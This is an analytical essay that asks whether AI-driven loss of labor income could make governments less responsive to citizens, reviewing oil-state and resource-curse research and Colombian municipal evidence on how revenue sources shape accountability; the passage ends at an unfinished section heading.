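# Government Responsiveness to Citizens as a Test of Political Disempowerment by AI

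## Why might a government that needs its citizens less also serve them less?

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that humans could lose influence over economies, cultures and states step by step as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and also put the argument to machine-learning researchers in a conference paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Earlier writing on AI catastrophe had mostly concerned deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new bioweapons, or AI systems that seize power abruptly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if every AI system does what its operator asks, ordinary people may still end up with little say over the institutions around them, because those institutions no longer need them.

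The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. For the state, it is roughly that governments have served people tolerably well because they could not function without them, that AI could take over much of what people do for governments, and that a government able to manage without its citizens has less reason to look after them. This is a prediction about how incentives would change. Whether anyone could detect the change early depends on which parts of it show up in data.

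### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system, such as software or a government, satisfies what humans want. They consider modern states fairly well aligned, though far from perfectly, and attribute this to two mechanisms. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering the government, by voting and answering public consultations. Implicit alignment comes from the government's need for its citizens. It needs taxpayers to fund it, soldiers to defend it, officials to carry out its decisions and workers to run the economy, and it gets little from people it leaves sick, unschooled or rebellious.

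The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on their populations for labor, taxes and military service. Competition for skilled workers gave governments a reason to build schools, and the need for a motivated mass army gave them a reason to extend political rights. Autocracies face some of this pressure too, because they have to staff their police and armies with people who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

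AI could weaken each of these dependencies. If AI systems produce much of a country's output, they also generate much of its tax revenue. Automated weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated surveillance would make it easier to stop the crowd from forming. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complex for citizens to understand or contest. Elections might continue throughout, so holding them would not show that a government still serves its citizens.

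David Duvenaud, a co-author, put the point more bluntly in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." But Kulveit and colleagues concede that "we have never seen" the absence of implicit alignment, so nobody can say directly how much of a government's good behavior is due to it and how much to voting.

### The return on investing in people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, reach a similar conclusion by asking why powerful organizations spend money on ordinary people. One reason is that people generate taxes or profits. The other is that they can affect who stays in power, by voting or by credibly threatening revolt. A government that taxes a varied economy collects more when its citizens become more productive, so it pays for schools, roads, courts and safety nets. Once AI does citizens' work more cheaply,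 a school no longer earns back its cost in later tax receipts. Drago and Laine anticipate the objection that parents will always want human teachers. They reply that this demand doesn't matter if nobody with money has an incentive to fund the school.

This argument is narrower than the one about implicit alignment, and spending on the elderly is an awkward case for it. Governments already spend heavily on pensions and on care for the very old, from whom they expect little further revenue. One could answer that workers pay taxes partly because they are promised a pension. Still, the spending suggests that votes have considerable influence on what governments provide, and people who lose their wages can still vote. Drago and Laine partly allow for this in a later essay in the series, where they write that cultures and institutions have great inertia and that an incentive does not guarantee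 an outcome. They expect incentives to prevail in the long run.

### From work to revenue

Together, the two arguments imply a chain of events. AI replaces human work, which lowers the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. Government revenue then shifts away from wages, citizens lose bargaining power, policy reflects their wishes less, and spending on them drops. The first three steps are economic and the rest are political. Any of them might not happen, even if the others did.

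In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modeled the economic steps for the European Union. Their model divides production into tasks that capital (machines and software) can perform and tasks that need people. In each sector, labor's share of income equals one minus the fraction of tasks that capital performs, so it falls when a task moves to capital. If AI creates new work for people as fast as it removes old work, the labor share stays the same and the later steps do not follow.

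A lower labor share need not make workers poorer. In the model, wages rise with output if firms can bring in all the capital they want, but fall if the capital stock is fixed. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the labor share in each of twelve industrialized economies is above the level at which wages would peak, which implies that a technology that lowered it would raise pay. The paper also warns of political dangers if workers own little of the capital. Citizens could therefore grow richer while their government comes to need them less. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome in their milder scenario, where prosperity hides the loss of influence.

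The effect on revenue depends on tax rates. Suppose a government taxes labor income at rate $\tau_L$ and capital income at rate $\tau_K$, and write $s_L$ for the labor share. Leaving aside consumption taxes and everything else, revenue as a fraction of national income is

$$\tau_L s_L + \tau_K (1 - s_L).$$

Suppose a hypothetical country taxes labor at 35 percent and capital at 20 percent. If labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 50 percent, revenue from labor falls from 21 to 17.5 percent of national income, while revenue from capital rises from 8 to 10 percent. Total revenue falls from 29 to 27.5 percent of national income, and the portion that comes from labor falls from 72 to 64 percent.

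Tax revenue that shrinks relative to the economy is a problem for the disempowerment argument. A state that taxes capital lightly runs short of money as work disappears, rather than becoming independent of its taxpayers. In the main scenario that Bastani and colleagues ran, capital takes over a further 5 percentage points of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but tax receipts grow more slowly, and the budget deficit widens by nearly one percentage point of value added (roughly, national income) if public services keep pace with demand. A finance minister in that position has a strong reason to keep people working and paying taxes.

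AI revenue can free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government taxes AI profits heavily and manages to collect the money, even from owners who live abroad. Drago and Laine assume that this will happen as AI companies grow. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a policy paper, urges governments to tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. But the paper attributes that loss of incentive to states living on taxes on AI capital, so its remedy would speed up the change it warns about. Kulveit and colleagues notice the same problem. If the state taxes AI and shares out the proceeds, citizens come to depend on the state's goodwill, and the state gains economic leverage over them.

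### From revenue to policy

The main precedent for the political steps is the rentier state, which lives largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its population. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, defined it by four conditions: rent, meaning income from owning a scarce resource, predominates in the economy; the rent comes from abroad; only a few people take part in generating it, while the majority distribute or spend it; and the government is its main recipient. In the Arab oil states he studied, oil supplied more than 90 percent of budget revenue and employed no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labor force. Taxes on a country's own AI companies would not obviously count as income from abroad, so the label fits the AI case loosely.

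Taxation could make a government more responsive to its citizens in two ways. First, rulers who need money have to bargain for it, and they give up some control over policy in return. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*, modeled how a need for revenue lets particular private groups gain control over public policy, and why some groups can use the market to avoid taxation more easily than others. Second, taxpayers want something for their money. Beblawi wrote that where citizens pay virtually no taxes, they are "far less demanding" about political participation.

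The effect depends on whether rulers or taxpayers drive the link between taxation and responsiveness. If rulers bargain with whoever pays taxes, they would still respond, but to fewer people. Influence would pass to AI companies and their owners, who can probably move their assets more easily than workers can move their income. If governments respond because taxpayers make demands, the public would demand less as it paid less tax, and surveys or turnout might show the change before policy did.

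The history behind the bargaining version of the argument is disputed. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that representation in European parliaments emerged where the state was already strong, and that it began as a legal obligation imposed by rulers and only later came to be seen as a right. If she is correct, a ruler's need for money explains less about how representation started than is assumed in the disempowerment argument. Her evidence is less relevant to whether an established democracy would decay after its tax base changed.

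The disagreement is sharpest over the vote, which citizens would keep even if they had no fiscal leverage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state which gets little from its citizens has less to lose by rolling back their rights. Duvenaud adds that people without jobs would have the time and motive to agitate, and that governments would restrict civil liberties to cope. Wiblin saw a tension in this argument, since people would be losing power because they had become so good at making trouble.

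In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a related objection. He writes that in scenarios of this kind every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies met with mobilization, conflict and reversals. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider attempts to use one system to restrain another and explain why these might backfire. But they do not estimate how strong an organized backlash would be, and their conclusion about states depends on that.

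*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough critical notes, agrees that states would have less reason to put citizens' interests first, but expects power to concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials rather than be lost to humans altogether. Income from capital, or taxes on AI, could replace wages. For most citizens, the two outcomes would look much alike, at least early on, because policy would track majority opinion less closely in both.

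The final step of the argument, from weaker political influence to lower spending, is the least secure. Beblawi reported that the oil states provided schooling, health care and other services free or at very low cost, and that these were usually adequate and sometimes excellent. He also described a government that handed out land, contracts and jobs as favors from the ruler. His account is hard to reconcile with the token-tax paper's statement that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. It suggests that generous spending and weak political influence can coexist, so a rising welfare budget would not by itself refute the claim of disempowerment.

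### What there is to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose several political indicators. One is the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it. Another is the role of AI systems in legal processes, policymaking and the security forces. A third, the closest to their main argument, is how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, but they do not say how to calculate it. They also admit that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points." Without them, nobody can tell whether a reading is normal or alarming.

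Duvenaud has mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Meanwhile, he and his coauthors have been collecting warning signs, and their *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* includes Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. The appointment shows AI entering government, but it doesn't show whether Albanian policy follows public opinion any less than before.

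Three quantities come closer to measuring the claim, and governments and researchers already collect much of the data for them. Responsiveness is how much a policy's chance of adoption rises with public support. If a legislature passes proposals with 80 percent support no more often than proposals with 20 percent support, responsiveness is zero, even if many of its laws happen to please the majority. Labor-tax dependence is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work. The third quantity is what the state spends on its citizens' welfare. Decoupling is a lasting weakening of the link between a state's policy and its citizens' preferences, between its revenue and their work, or between its spending and their welfare.

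Labor-tax dependence measures a possible cause of worse government, while responsiveness and spending are outcomes. Drago and Laine blur this distinction when they write that the intelligence curse will be "taking hold" once government revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo than like the average rich country's. They also cite Norway as a state that took in oil money and served its people well. A shift in revenue shows that a government has less incentive to serve its citizens, but only the outcomes can show whether it actually serves them less. The tax measure also misses part of the cause, because a state that automated its army and police while still relying on income tax would need its citizens much less without any change in its labor-tax dependence.

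## Are governments that live on oil revenue less accountable?

Oil has let dozens of governments pay many of their bills without taxing most of their people, and political scientists have argued for more than two decades about how this affected their politics. The claim that oil or mineral income makes governments less democratic or less accountable is called the political resource curse. The evidence supports a narrow version of this claim, that since about 1980 autocracies with a lot of oil have become democracies much less often than autocracies without it. There is little good evidence that oil revenue brings down established democracies, and the main cross-country studies do not measure whether policy follows public opinion.

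### The correlation and the objection to it

Political scientist Michael Ross's 2001 paper *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* began the statistical debate. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that countries more reliant on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after he controlled for income and several other differences. The pattern extended beyond the Middle East. He suggested that one reason is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and spend heavily on jobs and favors in return for loyalty, both of which reduce the demand for a say in government.

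In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), Ross tested the tax part of this explanation, again with 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He tested two versions of the idea that taxation leads to representation. In the first, people resent taxes themselves, so a government that takes a larger share of their income has to give them more say. In the second, people weigh taxes against the public services they get, and demand more say when taxes rise relative to services. Ross found support only for the second.

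That result makes labor-tax dependence harder to use as a warning sign. If Ross is right, citizens would make weaker demands of a government that taxed them less while keeping up their services, but might demand as much as before from one that cut taxes and services together. The tax figure would look similar in both cases, so interpreting it also requires knowing what the state provides.

Later data show a clear raw correlation between where a government gets its revenue and how democratic it is. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) lists eighteen countries where non-tax revenue averaged at least 13 percent of GDP between 1990 and 2010. Non-tax revenue is government income that does not come from taxing residents, and in these countries most of it comes from oil, gas or minerals. Only two of the eighteen, Botswana and Timor-Leste, averaged at least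 50 out of 100 on Polity, an index of how democratic a country's political procedures are, compared with half of all developing countries in the data.

But oil might contribute little to this lack of accountability. Suppose a country had a weak state and a powerful ruling family long before anyone drilled a well. It might have failed to develop an income tax or hold elections for those reasons, even without oil. It would also look unusually dependent on oil because the rest of its economy was small. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that lasting, unobserved differences of this kind between countries were the most serious source of bias in the earlier studies.

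Their remedy was to compare each country with its own past, usually through a regression with fixed effects. This gives each country its own baseline, which accounts for anything about the country that never changes, such as its geography or colonial history. The regression compares Saudi Arabia in years of high oil income with Saudi Arabia in years of low oil income, rather than with Sweden. It does the same for every other country and averages the results. Fixed effects for years similarly account for events that affect all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War.

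Many of the studies in this debate use some variant of the equation

$$D_{i,t} = \rho D_{i,t-1} + \beta R_{i,t-1} + \alpha_i + \lambda_t + e_{i,t}.$$

Here $D_{i,t}$ is the democracy score of country $i$ in year $t$, $R$ is its oil income or revenue, $\alpha_i$ is the country's baseline, $\lambda_t$ is the effect of the year and $e$ is everything else. Researchers usually add control variables such as income per person. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of revenue on the score one year later, and $\rho$ is the portion of last year's score that carries over into this year's. If revenue changes permanently, the effect builds each year toward $\beta/(1-\rho)$. When $\rho$ is 0.9, the eventual effect is ten times the one-year effect, so a small error in $\rho$ can greatly change the estimate of the eventual effect.

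Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800. In their main regression, which covers 163 countries up to 2006, more oil income went with a slightly higher democracy score a year later. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in 8 of them and rise in 19. There was no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

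Michael Herb found in 2005 that the link between resources and autocracy disappears if national income excludes resource wealth, according to Prichard and colleagues. Researchers expect rich countries to be democratic, and oil raises a country's measured income, so oil states look less democratic than expected for their income when they would look ordinary without the oil. Thad Dunning argued in 2008 that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries, because a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, who then have less reason to resist elections.

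### When governments took the oil money

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that most of it came from before the 1970s, when few states collected the large resource revenues that the theory concerns. No country produced $100 of oil per resident (in 2007 dollars) until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. In the earlier period, a handful of international companies also kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. During the 1970s, governments nationalized their oil industries or forced better terms on the companies. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

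The contrast between the two periods is visible in the raw rates. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7 percent for countries without oil and 1.6 percent for countries with it. Among countries producing more than $500 of oil per person, the rate was 0.7 percent.

Haber and Menaldo's objection applies to these simple rates, so Andersen and Ross also reran the original regressions, with fixed effects for countries and years, but let the effect of oil change after a chosen date. When they set that date at 1982, or at any later date they tried up to 1990, oil income has a negative and statistically significant effect afterward. The correlation therefore remains when each country is compared with its own past, as long as the regression lets oil's effect change after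 the 1970s.

The size of the effect depends heavily on that date. In the version Andersen and Ross find more plausible, if the change came in 1980, an increase of about $2,600 in yearly oil income per person, a typical difference in their data, lowers the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. Moving the change to 1984 raises the drop to 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross explain that any single date is somewhat arbitrary, because nationalization took five or ten years and happened at different times in different countries. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalization caused the change, because they lack reliable data on it.

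Even on their account, a researcher would learn little about a government's politics by tracking its oil revenue. They estimate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores over time among consistent oil producers after 1984.

Andersen and Ross also criticize the country-by-country part of Haber and Menaldo's work. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, so someone looking at a graph of any one of them might conclude that oil had done no harm. But countries without oil became much more democratic over the same years, so the effect appears only as a widening gap between the two groups. Any attempt to spot decoupling faces the same problem, because a government could hold steady or even improve on every measure while its revenue kept it from improving further.

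Haber and Menaldo had anticipated some of this by testing the difference between each resource-reliant country's score and the scores of its neighbors without such resources. Andersen and Ross repeated four tests of this kind but allowed oil's effect to change in 1980. The later effect was negative in all four tests and significant in three. These results reasonably support Andersen and Ross's position, though they come from the same data in which the two found the break.

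Benjamin Smith and David Waldner raise a different doubt in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021). They argue that scholars mistook a regional pattern, produced by a particular set of historical events in the Middle East and North Africa, for a worldwide one. Dating the curse to the 1980s does not resolve this doubt, because the oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf stayed autocratic while much of the world democratized.

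Prichard and colleagues partly tested whether the pattern is purely regional by repeating their analysis without the Middle East and North Africa. Most of their results held but were slightly weaker, and a few dropped just below statistical significance. This counts against a purely regional explanation, but few countries with high non-tax revenue remain to compare. Ten of the eighteen countries with the most non-tax revenue are in that region. Two of the other eight were democracies on average, fewer than the half one would expect among developing countries, but eight countries are too few for a precise estimate.

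### Measuring revenue instead of oil

Most of these studies measure the value of the oil a country produces, but the theory, like the argument about AI, is about the money that reaches the government. These amounts can differ a good deal. Haber and Menaldo collected figures on governments' reliance on resource revenue for only eighteen countries. In those countries, the correlation between this reliance and resource income was 0.65, so production is an imperfect substitute for revenue.

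Prichard and colleagues measured revenue directly, in a new dataset covering 188 countries from 1990 to 2010, and matched it with democracy scores for 159 countries. International databases often record corporate taxes on oil companies together with ordinary taxes, which makes an oil state look as though it taxes its citizens. The researchers moved these payments into non-tax revenue. They then calculated tax reliance, the share of government revenue, excluding foreign aid, that comes from taxes other than those on natural resources. It averaged 91 percent in Senegal and 22 percent in Nigeria.

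Tax reliance is the measure in this literature closest to the disempowerment argument. But it does not isolate dependence on labor taxes, because it counts a tax on a software company's profits the same way as a tax on wages. A state that replaced its income tax with a tax on AI companies could show no change in tax reliance.

Prichard and colleagues' estimates of how tax reliance affects democracy depend on the method they use. A plain fixed-effects regression shows practically no effect. They distrust that result because fixed effects bias the estimates when the regression also includes the previous year's democracy score, especially when the data cover few years. They put more weight on two other methods.

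One method is system GMM (generalized method of moments), which uses a country's earlier revenue and earlier changes in revenue to stand in for its current revenue. This reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of democracy on taxes for an effect of taxes on democracy. The method also uses differences between countries that plain fixed effects discard. A skeptic could object that Haber and Menaldo distrusted those very differences. A stricter form of GMM, which relies on changes within countries, found no significant effect.

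The other is a mean group estimator. It fits a separate regression to each country and averages the results, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain the findings. It also corrects for worldwide shocks and for democracy spreading between neighbors. However, it cannot separate cause from effect, which matters here because Prichard and colleagues found that a country's past democracy score helps predict its later tax revenue, and vice versa.

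The estimates can be converted into points that a country would lose on the 0–100 democracy scale from a ten-point change in its revenue.

| Method | Ten-point fall in tax reliance | Non-tax revenue up by 10 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fixed effects, after one year | 0.0 (not significant) | 0.7 (not significant) |
| System GMM, after one year | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| System GMM, eventual effect | 11.9 | 21.6 |
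| Mean group, eventual effect | 2.1 | 15.5 |

The two estimates of the eventual effect of tax reliance differ almost sixfold. A move from Senegal's level to Nigeria's would mean a loss of about 80 points by one estimate and about 14 by the other. Eighty points is roughly the gap between the United States and Kazakhstan, and 14 is the gap between Malawi and Niger.

The larger estimate is probably too high because it extrapolates a one-year relationship indefinitely, using the formula $\beta/(1-\rho)$. When Prichard and colleagues estimated the effect across a five-year gap, controlling only for income, a ten-point fall in tax reliance lowered the democracy score by 2.4 points. Their one-year equation with the same control would predict a loss of about 7 points after five years. Applying the long-run formula to the five-year estimate gives an eventual loss of just under 5 points. A cautious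 benchmark is therefore a loss of 2 to 5 points on the 100-point scale for each ten-point fall in tax reliance, or 0.2 to 0.5 per point. Given the fixed-effects result, the effect could also be zero.

Splitting tax reliance into tax and non-tax revenue is more informative than measuring their combined effect. More non-tax revenue goes with less democracy in nearly every specification, though not always significantly, while the association between tax revenue and democracy is positive in some specifications and negative in others. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that unearned money helps rulers stay in power than the claim that having to tax people forces rulers to listen. If that is right, a government that lost its income from taxing work, with no windfall to replace it, would not be in the position of an oil state. The danger would come from a large new source of money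 that ordinary residents did not supply.

### Surviving autocracies and failing democracies

Oil revenue might turn democracies into autocracies, or it might help existing autocracies survive. An average effect on a 100-point democracy scale doesn't separate the two. Many oil states were already so undemocratic when the money arrived that their scores had little room to fall, so revenue could affect them mainly by preventing democratization. Prichard and colleagues therefore estimated the yearly chance that a country would switch between democracy and autocracy.

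An otherwise typical autocracy in the developing world has a 4.2 percent chance of becoming a democracy in a given year if its non-tax revenue is 2 percent of GDP. The chance falls to 1.6 percent when non-tax revenue is 10 percent of GDP, and to 0.44 percent when it is 20 percent. If these chances stayed constant for twenty years, about 58 percent of the first group of autocracies would democratize, compared with 27 percent of the second and 8 percent of the third.

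The figures are imprecise. At 20 percent of GDP, the margin of error runs from zero to 1.3 percent a year. The calculation also assumes that unmeasured differences between countries are unrelated to their revenue, an assumption that Haber and Menaldo rejected. A version with fixed effects can use only the 29 countries that changed regime during the period, and these include almost no major oil producers. In that small sample, the estimated effect of non-tax revenue was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

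Still, several approaches give results in the same direction. Using different data on oil and a different period, Andersen and Ross found that oil-rich countries democratized at less than half the rate of others after 1980. Ross's 2013 literature review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. It also links oil to some types of corruption and, under certain conditions, to violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries.

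The evidence that such revenue destroys democracies is much weaker, partly because so few democracies failed. The 29 countries that changed regime went through 46 transitions to democracy and 16 to autocracy. For a typical developing democracy, Prichard and colleagues put the yearly chance of becoming an autocracy at 0.7 percent if tax reliance is 90 percent and at about 7 percent if it is 20 percent. The higher figure is very imprecise, with a margin of error from zero to almost 19 percent.

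Non-tax revenue alone makes less difference. Raising it from 2 to 20 percent of GDP, with taxes held at an average level, increases the chance of breakdown from about 1 percent a year to 2 percent, which is not a statistically significant effect. A significant effect appears after five years, but it disappears when Prichard and colleagues add fixed effects or classify countries by a cutoff on the Polity scale. They suggest that democratic institutions limit the political damage from resource money. By their estimates, democracies would be in the greatest danger if they had plentiful non-tax revenue and collected very little tax, unlike Norway, which has oil wealth but still taxes its residents heavily.

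These data offer little evidence on whether the effect reverses when a government loses its oil revenue. Andersen and Ross point out that most countries that began producing oil or minerals were still significant producers when the data ended, so few governments could be observed afterward. Oil income does rise and fall with prices, and if lower income weakened a ruler's hold on power, democracy should have tended to move in the opposite direction from oil income. Haber and Menaldo found this pattern in only eight of 53 countries. But a price slump is a weak test, because a ruler who expects prices to recover can borrow or draw on savings in the meantime.

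### How long the effect takes

The longer politics takes to respond to a change in revenue, the more warning a revenue measure could give. With the break placed in 1982, Andersen and Ross estimated that an extra $1,000 of oil income per person lowers the democracy score by 0.2 points over one year and by 1.1 points over five. They expect a delay because political institutions change slowly and because most oil-rich states have savings funds that protect their budgets from a bad year.

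Prichard and colleagues also found that effects were mostly larger after three or five years than after one. Their main system GMM equation implies that half of the eventual effect of tax reliance arrives within about five years and nine-tenths within sixteen. Both estimates depend on the same value of $\rho$ that seems to exaggerate the eventual effect, so sixteen years may well be too long.

The history of oil suggests another estimate, a delay of roughly five to ten years between governments taking the money and the difference appearing in regime data. Nationalizations peaked between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross first find a clear negative effect when they date the change to the early 1980s, and their estimate is largest when they date it to the mid-1980s.

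Part of that delay may have had nothing to do with oil. Democracy spread quickly through the rest of the authoritarian world in the 1980s and 1990s, and oil-funded rulers stood out because they resisted it. Oil revenue could have strengthened them years earlier, but no one could have seen this until other autocracies began to fall. The time needed to detect an effect therefore depends on how fast the effect builds up and how much the comparison countries are changing.

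### Regime type is not responsiveness

These results all concern regime type, meaning whether a country counts as a democracy and how democratic its procedures are. They don't measure responsiveness to public support for particular policies. Prichard and colleagues defend democracy scores as a useful proxy for accountability more broadly. The proxy is sensible for comparing Nigeria with Senegal, but much less helpful for an established democracy, where policy could drift away from public opinion for years while elections remained competitive and the score stayed at the top of the scale.

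They come closest to measuring accountability itself in a check that uses a World Bank index of it. A ten-point fall in tax reliance was associated with a score about 0.11 lower three years later, on an index that runs from roughly −2.5 to 2.5. The result was statistically significant and held at five years. But the index combines judgments about things like free elections and a free press, so a government could score well while ignoring what most people wanted on taxes or health care.

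Studies of oil revenue estimate the size and delay of its effect on regime scores, which are a coarser measure than the government responsiveness that the disempowerment argument predicts will decline. Responsiveness might decline before regime scores do, since a government can become less responsive without rewriting the constitution or canceling an election. Responsiveness might also not decline at all in a country whose voters can still remove the government. Cross-country data on regimes cannot show which of these happens.

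## Does the source of revenue change behavior within one country?

Towns in one country share a constitution, a legal system and a colonial past, so none of these can explain why one town's government performs better than another's. Comparing towns therefore removes many of the differences between countries that Haber and Menaldo suspected were behind the link between oil and autocracy. Researchers can also measure narrower outcomes than the type of regime, such as whether the tap water is safe, and can sometimes decide at random who pays a tax.

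In the most careful of these comparisons, local governments did more with tax revenue than with oil money. In experiments, people who paid a tax usually became somewhat more willing to scrutinize or punish whoever spent it, but nobody has yet shown that this explains the difference in how local governments behaved. The local evidence also may not apply to national governments, because a mayor with oil money still answers to national courts and auditors, while a national government funded by a windfall might have no comparable oversight.

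### Taxes and oil royalties in Colombia

*Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) compares the two kinds of money in 969 Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2011. The municipalities help provide schooling, health care and water. On average, they get 63 percent of their revenue from earmarked central government transfers and 13 percent from local taxes. Those that produce or ship oil also receive royalties, which companies pay the state for the resources they extract. Royalties average 23 percent of revenue in these oil municipalities.

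Comparing high-tax towns with low-tax ones would be misleading, because residents who want better schools may agree to higher taxes to pay for them. The demand for schools would then explain both the taxes and the schools. Martínez therefore looked for changes in revenue that nobody in the town had chosen.

For taxes, Martínez used revisions of the official land registers, which list the property values on which owners pay tax. A national agency is supposed to revise each register every five years, but urban revisions in his data came more than eleven years apart on average. A revision raises property tax revenue by about 25 percent. Martínez checked whether thirty other features of a town, including its other revenues, its politics and its crime, changed around the time of a revision. Only the number of parties running for the council did, and one change in thirty is about what one would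 expect by chance.

For royalties, he used the world price of oil. Colombia supplies less than 1 percent of world oil exports, so events in a Colombian town do not move the price. He multiplied each town's average royalties from 2000 to 2004 by the oil price in each later year, which predicts how much the town would receive if its output never changed. He then estimated

$$y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \delta_{d,t} + \beta_T T_{i,t} + \beta_R R_{i,t} + u_{i,t}.$$

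Here $y$ measures public services in town $i$ in year $t$. The baseline $\alpha_i$ and the year effect $\delta_{d,t}$ work as in the cross-country regressions, except that each department (a region like a US state) has its own year effect. $T$ is the part of property tax revenue that register revisions predict, and $R$ is the part of royalties that the oil price predicts. The regression tests whether $\beta_T$ is larger than $\beta_R$.

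Martínez measured four services: school enrollment among children aged 6 to 14, infant mortality, the share of poor residents with subsidized health insurance, and an index of water quality. This choice favors royalties, because towns were legally required to spend at least 75 percent of their royalties on education, health, water and sanitation until they met certain targets, and most recipients had not yet met most of the targets. But towns could spend nearly all their property tax revenue as they liked.

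Even so, an extra 10,000 pesos of property tax per resident, a little under 2 percent of an average municipality's revenue, raised enrollment by 1.4 percent and improved the water index by 14 percent. The same sum in royalties had almost no effect on either. A register revision also made a town 3 percentage points more likely to insure all its poor residents. Neither kind of revenue had a detectable effect on infant mortality. Martínez describes the effects of tax revenue as at least ten times larger than those of royalties, but the exact ratio means little because the royalty effects are close to zero.

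Martínez found no improvement in services in oil towns over seven years, which makes it less likely that mayors were saving the windfall in case the oil price fell, or spending it on large projects that take years to finish. He also found no reliable difference in how much of each kind of revenue the towns spent, and they put nearly all of both into construction and equipment. But an extra 10,000 pesos of property tax per resident was associated with 1.4 more schools in the municipality, against 0.007 for the same amount in royalties. Bad management regardless of revenue source is also unlikely to explain the gap, because register revisions improved services in oil towns too.

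Local officials evidently misused some of the royalty money. Martínez collected 1,381 disciplinary cases against them and found that 10,000 pesos of royalties per resident raised a mayor's chance of prosecution by 1 percentage point, from a base of 19 percent. Removals from office also rose. In the oil town of Yopal, the mayor provided spa treatments for city hall workers. In Arauca, officials gave an informal firm $5 million of royalties to manage, and the firm went bankrupt.

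Martínez attributes the difference to accountability, but his evidence for this is weaker. He suggests that residents who notice a higher tax bill know the mayor has more money to spend, and can blame the mayor if services don't improve. Residents of an oil town may know that their government is rich, but not whether it is richer this year than last. Protests about public services did become more common after tax revenue rose and slightly less common after royalties rose, but neither the effects nor the gap between them is statistically reliable. Colombian mayors also cannot be reelected, so any pressure from voters must have come from something other than the prospect of reelection.

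### Windfalls that did less harm

Studies of other countries disagree about how general this is. Martínez reports that Lucie Gadenne found a similar contrast in Brazil, where municipalities that joined a program to modernize tax collection improved their school buildings, while larger transfers from higher levels of government had no effect. But he also cites work by Lars-Erik Borge and coauthors on Norwegian municipalities with hydroelectric income, which found that extra power income reduced the efficiency of public spending less than extra revenue from other sources did, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

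*Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* (Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter, 2025) contrasts the Colombian results with a 2024 study by Bancalari and Rud, which found that spending funded by mining royalties in Peru stimulated local economies and raised household welfare. *Spreading Jam* also cites evidence that royalties did more for Colombian households after 2012, when the government changed the rules. The reform cut the share going directly to producing regions from 80 to 28 percent and sent much of the rest to poorer places. It also required municipalities to propose projects, which boards then assessed and approved. Because several things changed at once, nobody can credit the boards alone. But supervision from above could provide some of the pressure on local governments that taxpayers are supposed to provide.

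Álvarez and colleagues studied how the reform affected local taxes in about 1,100 municipalities. Those that gained royalties collected nearly one peso less in tax for each peso gained, so their total income hardly changed. Those that lost royalties collected more tax, but not enough to make up the whole loss. In Indonesia, by contrast, districts that received resource revenue after a 1999 reform spent more without lowering local taxes, according to *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior*.

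The Colombian pattern makes labor-tax dependence harder to use as a warning sign. A government with a new source of money may choose to tax its residents less even though they earn as much as before. Its measured dependence on them would fall, but if the money ran out, it could at least partly return to taxing them, which it could not do if they had lost their wages.

Windfalls might also make government worse even if citizens demand as much of it as before. In *The Effect of Oil Windfalls on Corruption*, Baragwanath Vogel (2020) modeled Brazilian towns in which oil money attracts corrupt candidates and makes it harder for voters to tell honest politicians from dishonest ones.

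### What paying a tax does to people

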